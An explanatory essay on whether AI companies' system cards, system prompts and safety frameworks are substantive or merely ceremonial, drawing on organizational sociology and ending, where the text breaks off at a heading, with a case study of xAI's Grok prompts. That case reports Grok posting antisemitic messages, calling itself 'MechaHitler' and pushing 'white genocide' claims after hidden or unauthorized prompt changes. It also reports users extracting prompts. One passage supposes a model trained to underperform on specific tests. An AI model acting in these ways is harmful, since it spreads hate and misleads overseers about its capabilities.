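# Telling Substantive from Symbolic Transparency in AI Company Disclosures

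## What AI companies publish and what symbolic compliance means

Companies that build large AI models publish how they tested a model, what instructions they give a chatbot, and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Much of this disclosure began voluntarily. Regulators, customers, journalists and researchers rely on these documents because they can seldom see inside the companies themselves. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise it publishes, but the company can also gain a reputation for being careful without changing how it works. Sociologists of organizations call this ceremonial or symbolic compliance, and have studied it for about fifty years in places such as schools, hospitals and personnel departments. Their concepts apply fairly well to AI companies, with some adjustment.

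### The documents and their readers

A *model card*, or *system card*, is a document that a developer publishes about a model's intended uses, test results, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. It described testing by more than 50 outside experts and compared an early version's answers to harmful requests with those of the released version.

A *system prompt* is the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it, though it shapes the answers they get. Anthropic has posted the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. They cover topics such as tone, formatting and how to handle sensitive requests.

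A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. These policies usually set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stated safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before releasing any model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

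Outsiders have to check each of these documents differently. A system card mostly covers tests the company has already run, and readers have to take many of the results on trust. A system prompt is a working part of the product, so users can compare it with the chatbot's behavior. A safety framework is largely a promise about what the company will do in the future, and much of it stays untested until a model comes near a threshold. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document those models and publish a summary of the training data.

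The people who know these documents are mostly specialists. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work in or advise on AI policy. Only 29% of the users knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. The figures for model cards were 32%, 76% and 70%. The share who have read these documents is presumably smaller, since people can know of a document without reading it. The researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts and referrals, which may have raised that group's figures.

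People want different things from disclosure depending on their work. Users in the survey cared more than the other groups about citations and sources, which help them judge a single answer. Policymakers gave more weight to training data, societal impact and independent audits. When builders imagined choosing between AI models, the share who put at least one governance feature (such as audits, benchmarks or documentation) in their top three rose from 56% to 77%. All three groups rated system prompts as important but much less available than they would like.

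### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Research on symbolic compliance goes back to a sociology article, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). It starts from the observation that researchers kept finding organizations that broke their own rules, left decisions unimplemented and evaluated their work too vaguely to control it. Yet formal rules, departments and programs kept multiplying, which was hard to explain if their purpose was to coordinate work.

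Modern societies develop shared ideas of what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, a safety program, or a research unit. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether they work in the case at hand. A myth in this sense may well be true. Organizations adopt these structures because society expects them.

Adopting the usual structures gives an organization *legitimacy*, whether or not they make it more efficient. Legitimacy is the acceptance that comes from appearing to act as outsiders think proper, and it brings money, staff and a better chance of survival. An organization without these structures looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan's example is economic forecasts that perhaps nobody in the firm reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite them as evidence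 that they were prudent.

The structures an organization is expected to have follow general ideas, but its daily work consists of particular cases, so the two can conflict. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even when no one is on the bus. The organization could refuse the outside demand, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that the structure is for show, or promise to reform later, but it would lose support by doing any of these. So it keeps the structure and lets the daily work differ from it, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Goals stay vague, managers delegate to professionals without looking too closely, and data on results tend to disappear (hospitals, in their example, try to ignore cure rates).

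A decoupled organization depends on good faith. Staff assume that colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and managers avoid inspection because it could expose the gap between policy and practice. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and governments often accept credentials and stated goals at face value, since that is easier and more stable than checking.

Meyer and Rowan illustrate their theory but don't test it, though they list tests that other researchers might run. They also limit the theory's reach by placing organizations on a continuum. At one end, customers can easily judge an organization's output, and efficiency decides who survives. At the other end are organizations such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise and whose standing depends on having the right forms. An AI company seems to belong at both ends. Its customers can tell within minutes whether a model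 writes working code, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether its test for help with biological weapons was any good. Under the theory, we would expect ceremony in that part of the business.

### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that researchers had focused on one kind of decoupling and missed a more common one.

*Policy–practice decoupling*, the familiar kind, occurs when an organization adopts a policy and does not carry it out. An AI company would be doing this if its safety framework called for a certain test before release and it kept releasing models without running the test. Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It called the release experimental and published a card about three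 weeks later. This is at most a borderline case, because decoupling is a lasting gap between policy and practice.

In *means–ends decoupling*, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does not serve its goal. One AI example is California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Legislators wanted Californians to be able to make informed choices about AI products, and hoped to ease worries about privacy and copyright. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what the companies posted. OpenAI gave a short general description that listed public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google wrote a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include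 copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the statute. The researchers judged that none of the three statements was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright, or to change training practices. The companies more or less complied with the law, but a novelist still cannot find out whether a model was trained on a particular book.

Bromley and Powell expect this second kind where it is hard to tell whether the means achieve the ends, and they name three consequences: internal structures grow more complex, the organization constantly reforms itself, and resources drift away from its core goals. AI safety fits this condition, since nobody has a settled method for showing that a given test or safeguard prevents a catastrophe. But the consequences are poor evidence on their own, because a company sincerely learning how to test dangerous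 models would also hire more evaluators and rewrite its framework every year.

### Disclosure as the ceremony

Meyer and Rowan's organizations protect themselves by avoiding inspection. *Openwashing* (Heimstädt, 2017) shows how openness can itself become the ceremonial structure, even though publishing information seems to invite inspection. The study looked at "open data" programs in New York, London and Berlin, where public bodies faced a growing expectation to share information but still preferred to control it. Heimstädt found that they handled this tension in three ways: selecting, or leaving out parts of the data or parts of the audience; bending the information to keep some control over what it represented; and orchestrating, or producing new information for a particular audience.

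All of these could have counterparts in AI. A company could publish the system prompt of one product and not another, report a safety score from the test settings that suit its model best, or write up an evaluation specially for launch day, all without stating anything false. But any disclosure involves selection, and a system card that included every test log would be unreadable. Selection is a sign of symbolic compliance only when it leaves out what a reader would need to judge the claim.

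Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a broader objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), an essay on the limits of transparency for holding algorithms to account. They argue that people can see a system's workings without understanding them, and can understand them without having any power over those who run the system. Smith and colleagues draw on the essay to argue that large amounts of documentation can even protect the powerful, if it looks open but is illegible to most people. Their survey partly supports this. Users who knew of system cards rated them less useful than builders did, but still gave them 69 out of 100, compared with the builders' 80. The more serious obstacle for ordinary users seems to be that most of them have never heard of system cards.

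### What vague law leaves to companies

Turning voluntary disclosure into a legal duty may not make it substantive, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American civil rights law suggests. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination at work without defining it clearly, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance looked like. They wrote antidiscrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and ran diversity training. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argues that many of these measures were largely symbolic, and that they then influenced how the law was interpreted. Lawyers on both sides, and eventually judges, came to treat the existence of a policy as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether it reduced discrimination, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them.

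Edelman's earlier papers, summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), find that laws encourage symbolic compliance when they are ambiguous, regulate procedures, and are weakly enforced. The papers also show that symbolic compliance does not always protect employers, since some courts held them liable despite their grievance procedures.

AB 2013 has all of these features. After objections about trade secrets and vague terms, legislators amended the bill to require only a "high-level summary" of training data instead of a "description". The statute prescribes no format and names no agency to enforce it. If courts and regulators accept the first companies' postings as the standard for a high-level summary, those companies will have defined the term. A company has even more discretion under a law that has it write its own safety framework, because it drafts the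 text by which others will judge it.

### Three gaps in AI data disclosure

Shen and colleagues combine much of this in their work on training data disclosure. They find three gaps between what disclosure laws are meant to achieve and what they actually achieve.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's goal and the disclosure needed to achieve it. For example, people cannot learn from a general description of the training data whether a model was trained on their name and likeness. The developer would have to answer membership queries, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a given item is in the training set. No current policy requires developers to do this.

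The *enforcement gap* is the difference between requiring companies to disclose information and making them do so truthfully. Because advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, Shen and colleagues examined how well those labels have worked. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency obtained just two court injunctions over misleading labels. Enforcement of AB 2013 looks no stronger. It would probably fall to California's attorney general under a general unfair competition statute, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A frank summary may also invite a copyright suit, which gives companies a financial reason to be vague. A regulator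 who could examine only the finished model could verify very little, because a model can train on a text without ever reproducing it.

The *impact gap* remains even when a disclosure is complete and accurate, because the disclosure puts pressure on a company only if people understand it and have an alternative to turn to. If every model that writes good news copy trained on copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no comparable model to switch to. Companies may also respond in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After the United States required allergen labels to list sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. Shen and colleagues do not think ordinary consumers could absorb full data disclosures, so they would aim the disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain them.

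These gaps line up with Bromley and Powell's distinction. Weak enforcement allows policy–practice decoupling because a company can skip or fudge the disclosure and probably face no consequences. A specification gap produces means–ends decoupling because the law requires the wrong thing, so even perfect compliance misses the goal. An impact gap also produces means–ends decoupling, because companies disclose the right information but nothing changes as a result.

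The match is not exact, because Shen and colleagues describe defects in laws, while decoupling is something organizations do. A weak law lets companies evade it but doesn't prove that they do. Anthropic faced the same weak enforcement as Google and wrote a fuller summary. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech and reveals trade secrets to competitors, and that its value to consumers is unclear. Shen and colleagues concede that the last argument echoes their own specification gap. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, the suit is open resistance, which most organizations avoid because it damages their legitimacy, but it doesn't mislead anyone about where the company stands.

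### Substantive and symbolic disclosure

A *substantive disclosure* changes what the company does, either directly or because outsiders can act on it. For example, a safety framework might lead a company to carry out a test it would have skipped, or a reader might spot a bad instruction in a published system prompt, forcing the company to remove it. A *symbolic disclosure* wins approval but leaves the company's conduct as it would have been without the disclosure. Only conduct that bears on the disclosure's purpose counts here, and writing and posting the document does not, since otherwise every disclosure would be substantive.

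Both definitions depend on a comparison with what the company would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. Counting disclosures does not solve this problem. Stanford researchers score AI developers on 100 transparency indicators, and Smith and colleagues report that the average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025. The drop is good evidence that companies were publishing less of what the index covers, but much weaker evidence about their conduct, since, as Shen and colleagues point out, it is unclear what effect each indicator is supposed to have. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, and studies of other industries have identified a fair number of them.

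The two definitions mark the ends of a scale. A single safety framework may firmly commit a company to certain tests but leave the decision to release entirely to its executives. Documents also move along the scale over time. A symbolic policy can gain staff and a budget until the company's practice matches it, and a policy that once constrained a company can weaken. Scholars of corporate responsibility disagree about what causes these changes. *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* describes two camps, one holding that transparency forces companies to live up to their policies and the other that some opacity helps them do so. It suggests that the answer depends on when, and for how long, a company is open. Some promises are *untested commitments*, meaning that the condition that would trigger them has not yet occurred, so the company's conduct cannot yet show where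 they belong on the scale.

A company's place on the scale doesn't reveal anyone's motives either. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence which ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) offers better evidence, drawn from 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it on purpose, while in others the gap emerged from local responses that nobody had coordinated across the firm. An uncoordinated gap could easily emerge at an AI company if the policy team writes a framework in earnest while the product team works to a launch date. Conversely, executives may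 approve a framework mainly for the good publicity, then find that it binds them once employees, journalists or a court begin to quote it.

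## How studies of other industries tell real policies from ceremonial ones

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a policy, so researchers studying other industries have instead checked whether the company did what the policy called for. This requires a record of conduct separate from the announcement. They used financial filings and databases for executive pay and share purchases, and reports that the US government collects from individual plants for pollution. These records let them measure decoupling across hundreds of companies.

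### Promises checked against a separate record

In the 1970s and 1980s, shareholders pressed large US companies to link executives' pay to results. Many boards adopted long-term incentive plans, under which the chief executive would receive shares and so gain or lose with the owners. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that many adopted a plan but used it little or not at all. The gap between adoption and use was visible because proxy statements, which shareholders receive before they vote, listed the grants as well as the plans. Companies had granted no shares under 54% of the plans. Early adopters seem to have wanted to link pay to results, while companies that adopted plans later, once they had become expected, were more likely to do so for show.

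The same researchers then studied buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, returning cash to shareholders. Share prices tend to rise when a company announces a buyback, but the announcement doesn't oblige it to buy anything. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) covers 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, a company bought 9% of the shares available under its plan in a given year.

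A low figure does not prove that a buyback plan was ceremonial, because plans set no dates and a company may run short of cash or decide that its shares have become too expensive. Westphal and Zajac therefore controlled for cash flow, debt, stock returns and industry. They found that companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because most of the directors had joined after the chief executive took over. Companies also bought less if their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had left their own plans unused. These effects were modest. Companies connected to firms that had bought nothing had purchases about two percentage points a year lower than companies connected to firms that had completed their buybacks. Still, the influence of board connections is hard to explain by cash and share prices alone.

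Baker, Veit and Powell point out in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that it is illegal for a company to announce a larger buyback than it expects to carry out. But a company's buyback record doesn't show whether managers changed their minds or never meant to buy.

Chemical companies made a much broader promise. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but the codes set no targets for reducing pollution, and members assessed their own progress with no required outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach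 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, evaluated the program using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that plants must report each year. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, which included years before and after the program began. The inventory includes both phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, and food coloring, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity instead of just adding up pounds. They then estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

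Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the program began, and in the main comparisons they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that method relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. It seems safe to conclude that Responsible Care did not make members cut toxic emissions faster than other firms, but the evidence that it slowed them down is much weaker. The program may have helped with things the inventory doesn't cover, such as emergency planning.

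A company can also mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, looked for this in thousands of companies from 46 countries between 2005 and 2008. They compared the share of a company's environmental impacts that it reports with the share of its total environmental damage that those impacts cause. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, gives the example of a railroad that emits 27 pollutants and reports 22 of them, or 81%, which looks very open. But if those 22 cause only 51% of the railroad's environmental damage, its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that reported only its worst pollutants would get a negative score.

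The separate record here came from Trucost, a firm that sells environmental data. Trucost estimates a company's environmental damage mostly from its revenue in each of 464 industries and the typical pollution of those industries, so this record is less direct than a count of shares. The score also gives zero to both a company that reports nothing and one that reports everything, although leaving out the companies that reported nothing hardly changed the results.

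### Why some companies follow through

Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, even though they presumably had more to hide. The effect was strongest in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. Their explanation is that activists and journalists watch these companies closely, so a flattering report is more likely to backfire.

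Government inspectors seem to have a similar effect. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study whether US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act complied better with the law after committing to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep it.

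King and Lenox drew a somewhat different lesson from Responsible Care, that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". They compared it with the US nuclear power industry, whose self-regulation was backed by a federal regulator and, by one scholar's account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The two findings are compatible, because a company that signs up under threat from a regulator may only want the threat to go away, while regular inspection gives it a reason to keep its word afterwards.

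Requiring companies to report their conduct may change it. From January 2004, US securities regulators required companies to disclose each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 buyback programs announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the market may explain part of the increase. But the rule is a useful model for AI policy because it left companies free to announce whatever they liked and only required them to report what they then did.

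Without a record like this, audiences may reward the announcement alone. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, analyzed more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that stock prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans, including plans they never put into practice. Adopting a plan for show also made other reforms less likely, such as changes that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. So praise for an AI company's new safety framework is weak evidence that the framework is substantive, and if the framework is symbolic, the praise may reduce the pressure on the company to do something that works.

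### What ethics staff saw inside technology companies

Records of shares and emissions show that a gap exists, but not how it comes about. To learn that, researchers have to talk to people inside the companies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics and were supposed to apply their employers' published ethical principles to products.

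Most of the obstacles they described were mundane. Ethics work depended on individuals with little institutional support, and product teams rarely made it a priority before a launch. Companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, and fairness is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganizations broke up teams, so an ethics specialist who had won a product manager's trust might have to start again with someone else.

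These problems could have arisen without any executive planning to ignore the principles. The account looks more like the muddle that Crilly and colleagues found in some multinational corporations. The interviews predate most of today's safety frameworks, and they concern ethics and fairness more than catastrophic risk. We also can't tell from twenty-five interviews how common these problems were, and frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk.

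### Ceremony that becomes real

A ceremonial policy can later become a real one. *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), by the sociologist Tim Hallett, studies an American elementary school where teachers had long worked largely as they liked, despite official rules on accountability. Then a new principal began to enforce the rules, watching classrooms and insisting on standard practices. Hallett calls this *recoupling*, which means bringing practice back into line with policy. The teachers found it deeply unsettling and fought back. The case shows that a dormant policy can still bind people once someone with authority decides to use it, but not that the policy was a good one.

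Outsiders can set off the same process. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) examines the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams and pipelines. It argues that banks which had talked publicly about responsibility found it increasingly hard to act otherwise, because activists and the banks' own staff held them to what they had said. *CSR as aspirational talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a theoretical essay on corporate social responsibility, goes further. It argues that companies often have to describe themselves as better than they are to improve, and that critics who attack every gap between talk and action may teach companies to promise less.

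If people who judge AI companies by their documents criticize a company more for missing an ambitious commitment than its rival for making none, the company will probably make fewer commitments. But a school, a banking standard and a theoretical essay can't show how often ceremonial policies become real ones. The larger samples are less encouraging. In the buyback study, companies that had left an earlier incentive plan unused later bought slightly fewer of the shares they had announced, so decoupling can become a habit. Companies deserve some time to meet an aspiration, and it seems reasonable to ask them for a date by which they should have met it.

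### Eight markers of a substantive disclosure

Economists have a related idea, the *costly signal*, which goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. A signal is informative if it is harder to fake than to send honestly. In Spence's example, a degree can show employers that someone is capable even if the course taught nothing useful, because less capable people find it harder to finish. A 200-page safety report may be expensive, but it isn't informative in this sense, because a careless AI company can pay for one as easily as a careful company can. Letting an outside laboratory test the model is more informative, because a careless company has more reason to fear the results.

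This idea and the studies above suggest eight *markers*, observable features of a disclosure that give evidence of whether it is substantive or symbolic.

*Specificity* matters most at the start, because an outsider cannot check a vague claim. The Responsible Care pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox note, a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. A specific commitment names the model, the test and the result that matters, so people can tell if the company breaks it.

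A *stated consequence* is what the company says it will do if a test goes badly. Without one, a company can run every test it promised, get alarming results and release the model anyway. The consequence also has to be believable. Under Responsible Care, the association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

*Timing before the decision* means that the testing and the disclosure come early enough to affect the release. None of these studies tests this marker directly, but a report published three weeks after a launch can't have helped outsiders object beforehand. The company may still have done the testing on time and published the results late, so a late report is stronger evidence that outsiders lacked the results when they needed them than that the testing itself was late.

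A *match with what is deployed* means that the document describes the product people are using. Checking for this is the AI equivalent of comparing an incentive plan with the shares granted under it. Companies update models, prompts and safeguards after release, so a system card that was accurate when published can be wrong a month later.

*Unfavorable content* counts because a company that only wanted approval would rather leave it out. The seriousness of the admitted problems matters much more than their number, as in Marquis and colleagues' measure. A system card that admits ten small flaws but omits the one test the model failed would score poorly on a measure like theirs.

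*Outside verification* means that someone the company doesn't control has examined the claim. The reviewers have to be what King and Lenox call "informed outsiders", with enough access to find bad news and enough independence to report it. Experiments on auditor independence suggest that it matters who pays the reviewers.

A *record of revisions* consists of dated earlier versions and an honest list of changes. If a company replaces a policy and removes the old text, nobody can compare its conduct with what it originally promised. Revision is not suspicious in itself. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the chemical industry answered King and Lenox's criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Those changes at least went in the direction the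 research recommended.

An *observed effect on a decision*, such as a company postponing a launch because of a test result, is the strongest marker, since it comes closest to the definition of a substantive disclosure. Few such cases are public, and the company usually chooses which ones to talk about.

Adding these eight markers into a single score would be a mistake, because a company could meet several of them with a precise, punctual and independently checked report on a risk that nobody is worried about. Companies can also learn to write for the markers, much as the employers Edelman studied learned which procedures impressed judges. A company may also have an innocent reason for missing a marker, such as when publishing a test in detail would help someone build a weapon. The markers are most informative when they concern the same claim and support the same conclusion.

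### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose an AI company publishes this sentence: "We rigorously test our most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release." Hardly anything could show that this apparent commitment was false, because the company decides which models are its most advanced, what counts as rigorous, and whether a preview for selected customers is a release. It also hasn't said what it will do with the results.

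The first thing to fix is the scope. "Before anyone outside the company uses a new model, including in a preview" removes the argument about which models count and when release begins. Next, the company has to name the test and say which version of the model will take it, because an early version may behave quite differently from the one that customers get. Then it needs a result that triggers an action, and someone else to confirm that the action worked. With invented numbers, the promise might now read:

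> Before anyone outside the company uses a new model, including in a preview, we will run the 300-question virology test in Appendix B on the version we plan to release. If the model answers more than 40% correctly, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has confirmed that our safeguards block at least 99% of the questions. We will publish both results, whatever they are, by the day of release.

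Outsiders could now detect several kinds of failure. A preview customer might have used the model before the date of the test. The company might publish a score of 45% without a laboratory report, or release day might pass without any results. Outsiders would still struggle to detect some failures, such as a test on the wrong version, and an employee or the laboratory would have to reveal them.

The new wording is more precise, but it doesn't show that 40% is the right threshold, or that a model which does badly on 300 virology questions is safe. If the test is poor, the company could keep its promise and still miss the goal, which is means–ends decoupling. The company might also train the model to do badly on those particular questions. Adding a sentence such as "We may depart from this policy where circumstances warrant" would remove most of the benefit of the new wording. If the company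 has good reasons to want flexibility, it could promise to publish and explain any departure, so that outsiders would still have something to check.

### Promises that have not come due

A company with an open buyback plan can buy shares on any trading day, so a year without purchases is evidence about whether the plan is real. But the most important clauses in a safety framework may go untested for years. For example, a company may promise to halt the deployment of any model that crosses a dangerous threshold. Until a model does, the company's behavior doesn't show whether it would keep that promise.

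In many cases the company also decides whether the condition has occurred. It designs the test, runs it and interprets the score. If it reads borderline results generously, the commitment may never take effect, and outsiders may believe the condition has not occurred when it has.

Smaller promises give some indication, since many fall due earlier. A framework may require a test every six months or a report to the board, and people can sometimes find out whether these happened. The link between unused incentive plans and unfinished buybacks suggests that a company's conduct under one policy helps predict its conduct under another, but the link was weak, so a punctual report is only slight evidence that a company would give up a profitable launch. Preparation is probably a better sign. A company that expects to need a safeguard will have built and tested it before its models reach the threshold,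 and will have decided who has the authority to stop a release. Another sign is whether the company moves the threshold as its models get close to it. Even with all of these signs, many important commitments are still untested, and nobody knows enough to call them symbolic.

### What the company would have done anyway

Even after a company has acted, it can be hard to tell whether its policy caused any improvement. Emissions from the US chemical industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied, but companies outside the Responsible Care program improved at least as fast as its members. A member's falling emissions were therefore weak evidence that the program worked.

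The AI industry has no sample comparable to the 3,606 plants. Only a few companies build the most capable models, most of them publish some kind of safety policy, and they differ in too many other ways for a comparison between any two to be reliable. Researchers can make rougher comparisons, between a company's conduct before and after it published a policy, or between a product that the policy covers and one that it doesn't. They can also check whether a decision went against the company's commercial interest. If a company delays a profitable model and cites a failed test as the reason, the policy probably had some effect. But companies also delay models because they lack chips or because the product isn't ready, and safety is a more flattering explanation. Internal documents written before the decision would be much better evidence than a blog post written after it, but outsiders rarely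 see them without a leak, an investigation or a lawsuit.

Comparing a company with its rivals can also mislead, because a disclosure can change how the rivals behave. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry as a whole improved faster after Responsible Care began, while members improved no faster than they had before. One interpretation they offer is that the program drew public attention to the firms outside it, which then improved. Similarly, if one AI company's safety framework leads customers and regulators to demand the same from its competitors, the competitors will start testing their models too, and comparing the companies will make the framework look less effective than it was.

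## xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025. Grok answers questions on its own website and on the social network X, where users bring it into a conversation by typing "@grok". Anyone can read a published prompt and see whether the chatbot follows it, so this should be one of the easier disclosures to check. But when Grok posted antisemitic messages two months later, xAI blamed instructions that were missing from the prompts it had published.

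### Two incidents and a promise

Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, its answers sometimes named Musk. Users then found a new line in the system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after people pointed it out.

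xAI wasn't posting its prompts anywhere at the time, but users could get Grok to repeat them. Babuschkin described this as deliberate. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," reads a post, since deleted, that the software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes. The policy was less clear than that, because the prompt also instructed Grok never to display it, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out. Babuschkin's explanation was that xAI only wanted to keep the text from turning up in answers by accident.

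On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning and bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person or publish the altered text.

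xAI made three promises in the same statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and which keeps a dated record of every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review. And a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock, so that xAI could respond faster when something went wrong. The first promise was broad, since xAI said the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* called it "a welcome step forward, if the company sticks with it".

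### The text missing from GitHub

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People went to the published prompts to find out why. Willison's best guess, in *13 posts tagged "xai"*, was an instruction that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

xAI gave a different explanation on July 12. An update to code "upstream" of the bot, at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, had caused the problem, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the update had added a set of old, retired instructions to what Grok received, and that it stayed active for 16 hours. After some experiments the company singled out three lines as responsible. In one of them, xAI had told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend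 people who are politically correct".

Willison looked for that line in the history of the published prompts and didn't find it. Anyone can repeat this check, because GitHub keeps the old versions. So for 16 hours Grok worked from instructions the public could not read, despite xAI's promise in May.

Willison later added two updates to the post, but neither retracts the finding about the missing line. Both concern a separate complaint, that Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, would not reveal its prompt. In the first, he says this may have been a display bug. In the second, he says that a prompt one user seemed to have extracted from Heavy may have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching.

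xAI's own account suggests an innocent explanation for the missing line. If xAI had retired the instructions before it began publishing prompts in May, they would never have been on GitHub, and the staff who maintained the published copy may not have known that Grok was receiving them again. The wording offers a little support for this. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, an article from May 2025, quotes the newly published prompt as describing Grok as "extremely skeptical", and the July instructions contain the same phrase, so the two texts could be versions of one prompt. Nothing on the record shows that xAI meant to hide the line, and xAI quoted it in a public apology, which a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to do.

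The gap still led a careful reader to the wrong line. It is also uncertain how much the prompt contributed to Grok's behavior. Another developer, Ian Bicking, objected that changing the prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so the model itself must have been part of the problem. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model. But on the same day Musk wrote, in a post that Maginative reproduced, that hours of work on the system prompt had failed to fix Grok because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Outsiders couldn't settle this, because only xAI could rerun the model with and without the three lines.

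### How a published prompt can differ from the one in use

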